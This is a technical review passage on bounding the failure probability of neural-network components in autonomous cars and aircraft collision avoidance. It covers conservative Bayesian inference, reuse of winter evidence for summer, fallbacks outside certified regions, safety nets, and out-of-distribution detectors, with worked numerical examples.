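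*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes the imprecise Dirichlet formula in its method, but its case study has no usage log to apply it to. In the case study, three language models read the hazard statements for a chemical, and a majority vote decides the answer. The study assumes that 20% of substances have one hazard statement and 80% have several, which gives an estimated failure probability between 0.036 and 0.062 for the system. Letting the 20% vary from 5% to 35% raises the upper end only to 0.067, so more tests of the models would narrow the range more than a usage log would. The range is probably too narrow, though, because the study repeated its tests on only nine substances.

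### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis of λ normally starts with a complete prior distribution, which specifies how plausible every possible value is. That much detail is hard to justify for a new system. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. It then finds which of the priors satisfying them gives the least favourable conclusion after the tests.

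Suppose the analyst believes with probability θ that λ is at most ε, and wants to show that λ is at most a larger number *b*. The system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The worst prior puts probability θ at exactly ε, because this is the acceptable value that makes passing least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *b*, because a system that is only slightly too unreliable has the best chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's confidence that λ ≤ *b* is then at least

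θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With ε = 10⁻⁴, θ = 0.9 and *b* = 10⁻³, about 830 failure-free tests raise the confidence to 95%. Without any prior belief, the binomial bound needs about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. The two 95% figures aren't equivalent, because the first is a degree of belief and the second is a property of a procedure.

In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, certificates supply this prior belief, where ε is *m* and 1 − θ is the doubt about the certificates. An analyst can also include doubt about the input distribution in 1 − θ. The claim "I am 90% sure that the proof is valid and that at most one input in 10,000 will fall outside *C*" is much weaker than a claim that specifies a complete density.

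The certificates help only if ε is below the target. If *m* is 0.03 and the target is 0.001, the belief that λ is at most 0.03 doesn't rule out a λ just above 0.001. Even a very long run of successes would leave the worst-case confidence at zero. The engineers would first have to enlarge *C* or find evidence for a smaller *r*.

The tests still have to resemble future use. Zhao and colleagues point out that the published theorems assume independent tests and a constant input distribution. They call changes in that distribution a major challenge for any argument based on past operation.

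A bound is also conservative only relative to the evidence and statistical model the analyst chose. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows this for a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. In one case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who distinguishes missed dangers from false alarms needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who counts all mistakes together needs about a thousandth as many, so discarding that information makes the result less cautious.

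Doubt about independence has an even larger effect. If the assessor isn't certain that successive decisions are independent, confidence first rises with the number of successes and later falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

### Reusing winter evidence in summer

If a car has driven safely through the winter, how much does this show about its safety in summer? Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to this question. The software stays the same, but the frequencies of rain, darkness and heavy traffic change. Their example starts with three beliefs:

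- The winter failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per scenario, with probability 0.8.
- The summer failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per scenario, with probability 0.8.
- Summer is no worse than winter, with probability 0.9.

The claim is that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence in this claim is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The study concludes that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

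The reported confidences are too high to be worst cases under these three beliefs. Without winter evidence, the formula in the previous section gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior satisfies all three beliefs and gives 0.847:

| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just above 10⁻³ |
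| 0.1 | Just above 10⁻³ | Just above 10⁻³ |

The paper leaves out its proof, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. With this prior, the 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 160 summer ones, so the published figure of 120 is at least the right order of magnitude.

More winter evidence can eventually lower the confidence. In the third row, the car never fails in winter but fails too often in summer, so a long run of failure-free winter scenarios makes this row more plausible relative to the others. If winter is safer, it is harder for summer to be no worse. After 10,000 failure-free winter scenarios, the same prior gives a confidence of only 0.755, less than the initial 0.8.

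The result also depends heavily on the 0.9 probability that summer is no worse. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the worst-case confidence would be 0.92 if the analyst were certain of this, but at most 0.765 if the probability were 0.8, which is lower than with no winter evidence.

In the example, the 0.9 is based on the share of adverse scenarios, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 other scenarios. The change of season then lowers its failure probability from about 0.00015 to 0.00010. But low sun might blind the camera in 2% of summer scenarios and cause a failure in 1 in 100 of these, which would raise the summer figure to about 0.0003. Comparing adverse shares would not detect this increase if "adverse" covers only rain, darkness and heavy traffic.

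Certificates can replace part of this belief with evidence. If the limit on *e* holds at every certified input, and unlabelled recordings show that *m* is lower in summer, then the summer bound can be worse only if *r* is higher. The analyst can therefore concentrate on whether the uncertified inputs have become harder.

### Handing over outside the certified region

Engineers can avoid relying on *r* by checking every input while the system runs. If the input lies in *C*, the network decides. Otherwise a fallback takes over, such as a simpler controller or a procedure for stopping safely. Let *f* be the probability that the fallback fails on an input outside *C*. Replacing *r* with *f* in the basic equation gives

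λ = *e*(1 − *m*) + *fm* ≤ *e* + *mf*.

For the braking controller, suppose *f* is at most 0.001 at every uncertified input. The table uses the rate of 4.71 cut-ins per hour from de Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings.

| Actual *m* | Bound without a fallback (*r* = 1) | Bound with the fallback | Average time between handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.00013 | 7 hours |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00019 | 2 hours |
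| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00037 | 42 minutes |

If the engineers expected *m* to be 0.03 and it is really 0.30, the bound with the fallback only triples and is still below 0.0004. But the car hands over ten times as often, so the error mainly reduces availability. If *e* and *f* both hold as limits at every input, λ can't exceed the larger of the two under any input distribution. The analyst then needs *m* only to predict how often the system will hand over.

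The same idea improves the earlier bound for a whole drive. Suppose the fallback takes over the first time the system leaves *C* and keeps control from then on. Let *m*₀ be the probability of starting outside *C*, δ the chance of leaving it at each step, and *f* the probability that the fallback fails during the rest of the drive. The probability of failure within *T* steps is then at most (*m*₀ + *T*δ)*f*. With δ = 10⁻⁶, an hour at ten steps per second added 0.036 to the earlier bound, but it adds only 0.000036 to this one if *f* = 0.001.

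These results depend on how reliable the fallback is on the inputs it receives, which are often the hardest. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard input is likely to make both channels of a two-channel system fail. Suppose a fallback fails in one of every 1,000 cut-ins overall, but all its failures occur in the uncertified 3%. Then *f* is 0.033, and the bound is about 0.0011 instead of 0.00013. The engineers therefore have to test the fallback on uncertified inputs.

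Some handovers also come too late. A car 12 m behind another and closing at 15 m/s has 0.8 seconds before it hits the car in front, so a fallback that needs a second to take control can't prevent the collision. If the fallback is an emergency stop, *f* must include the chance that another car hits the stopping vehicle from behind.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case, because engineers can use the specification as the fallback. The specification is a table that lists the correct advice for each state, but the full table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and a recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it makes some mistakes. A "safety net" is a small table that stores the correct entries for the states where the network is wrong. During flight, the program looks in the safety net first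 and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested many network designs on simplified systems for horizontal and vertical advice. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each and gave the correct advice for at least 97% of the table. The network and its stored corrections together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

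The combined system reproduces every entry in the table, so its agreement with the table doesn't depend on an input distribution. A larger *m* increases memory use instead of reducing availability. A full-scale system could still need too much memory, since three per cent of a 200 GB table is 6 GB, before adding anything to identify the stored states. The guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so λ still includes any collisions that the table's own advice would cause.

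The new safety net checks the network only at the table's grid points. A real aircraft is almost always between grid points, so the guarantee applies only if the program first rounds the measured state to a grid point, and *e* must then include the effect of rounding. An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover the states between grid points too, but only for a reduced version of the problem in which both aircraft's speeds and the time to closest approach were fixed. It divided this reduced problem into 304,000 boxes and stored the table entries for every box that the verifiers couldn't prove correct.

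The overall accuracy of such networks does not show where they make mistakes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares several networks with the lookup tables for a drone collision-avoidance system. In states that require an avoidance manoeuvre, the networks agree with the table only about 57% to 70% of the time. A fallback in this system would therefore receive many of the states where a wrong answer matters most. The original table can handle them, but a cruder fallback might not.

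### Missed detections and the cost of checking

A run-time check can wrongly accept an input that lies outside *C*. Let *v* be the probability of this for an uncertified input. In the worst case, the network fails on every such input, and the bound becomes

λ ≤ *e* + *mf* + *mv*.

With *m* = 0.03 and *v* = 0.01, the last term is 0.0003, which more than triples the braking controller's bound of 0.00013. An error in *m* also matters more, because *v* may be much larger than *f*.

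Checking a number against a list of boxes is exact, apart from programming errors, so *v* can be zero if the certificate covers the network's actual input. If the certificate covers physical states instead, the check has to rely on a measurement. A radar might measure a gap of 10.3 m when the true gap is 9.9 m and *C* begins at 10 m. The engineers can accept only measurements at least half a metre inside *C*, so that only a radar error larger than that can cause a missed detection. If each metre of gap near the edge contains 1% of cut-ins, this margin sends another 0.5% of cut-ins to the fallback.

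Checking whether an input is in a certified region takes little memory or time when there are only a few variables. For the 304,000 boxes in the earlier safety net, a map with one yes-or-no bit per box would take 38 kB, and the program could calculate from the state which bit to read. With images, a simple program might compare each new picture with every certified ball. For balls around the 60,000 MNIST training images, this takes up to 47 million pixel comparisons per picture. Coverage is a bigger problem than speed, because a new photograph will hardly ever fall inside a small ball around an old one.

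Running a verifier on each new image would avoid the need for stored balls. But because nobody has labelled the new image, the verifier could show only that all nearby images get the same answer, not that the answer is correct. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, accepting every image with such a certificate would give an inside error of about 0.22.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

Exact checks rarely cover enough images, so many systems instead use an out-of-distribution detector, a program (often a learned one) that tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and distinguish several kinds of problem input. For a European car's traffic-sign reader, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but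 may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the training data.

None of these distinctions matches the boundary of *C*. A type of image can be certified or uncertified regardless of how common it is. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images may accept a familiar sign that the network never learned properly. An exact check accepts only inputs that the proof covers, whereas a detector's acceptance shows only that the input resembles earlier data, so the analyst still needs labelled tests to find out how often the network fails on accepted inputs.

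The detector's miss rate also depends on the input distribution, even though the run-time check was supposed to make that distribution less important. A detector might miss 5% of snowy images but 80% of images from a dirty lens. With *m* = 0.03, *mv* would be 0.0015 if all the uncertified images showed snow and 0.024 if they all came from a dirty lens. A test on a standard collection of unusual images can't show which figure applies on the road.

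Some monitors use measured conditions instead of the image alone. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose one for a self-parking car. During operation, a Bayesian network combines lighting, fog, rain and speed with evidence about the object detector's data, robustness and testing to estimate the probability of correct behaviour, with a variance. This estimate can warn of difficult conditions but doesn't establish that a particular input is safe.

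Their example of learning the domain's limits from simulations also shows how such rules can go wrong. For a car driving at 60 km/h in light rain, one printed rule puts some combinations of light and visibility outside the domain, while another puts the same combinations inside. In heavier rain at the same speed, the rules put the car inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. Engineers would have to correct these rules before using them to decide when the car hands over control.

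A learned monitor also needs its own evidence. In an example from *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, the assessor starts out 90% sure that a monitor makes at most about one mistake in ten billion decisions. By the conservative formula, the assessor would still need to see about 840 million decisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the monitor makes at most one in a billion. False alarms are especially hard to count because, when the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

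Detectors can still reveal faults that an exact membership check can't. Hodge and colleagues give the example of one software module that passes a temperature in Celsius to another that uses Fahrenheit. The wrong number may lie well inside *C*, so the exact check accepts it, but a detector might flag it because it doesn't fit the other readings. If the network is used only on inputs that both the check and the detector accept, the detector's false alarms reduce availability but don't weaken the proof for the remaining inputs. The fallback then also has to be reliable on the certified inputs that the detector rejects.
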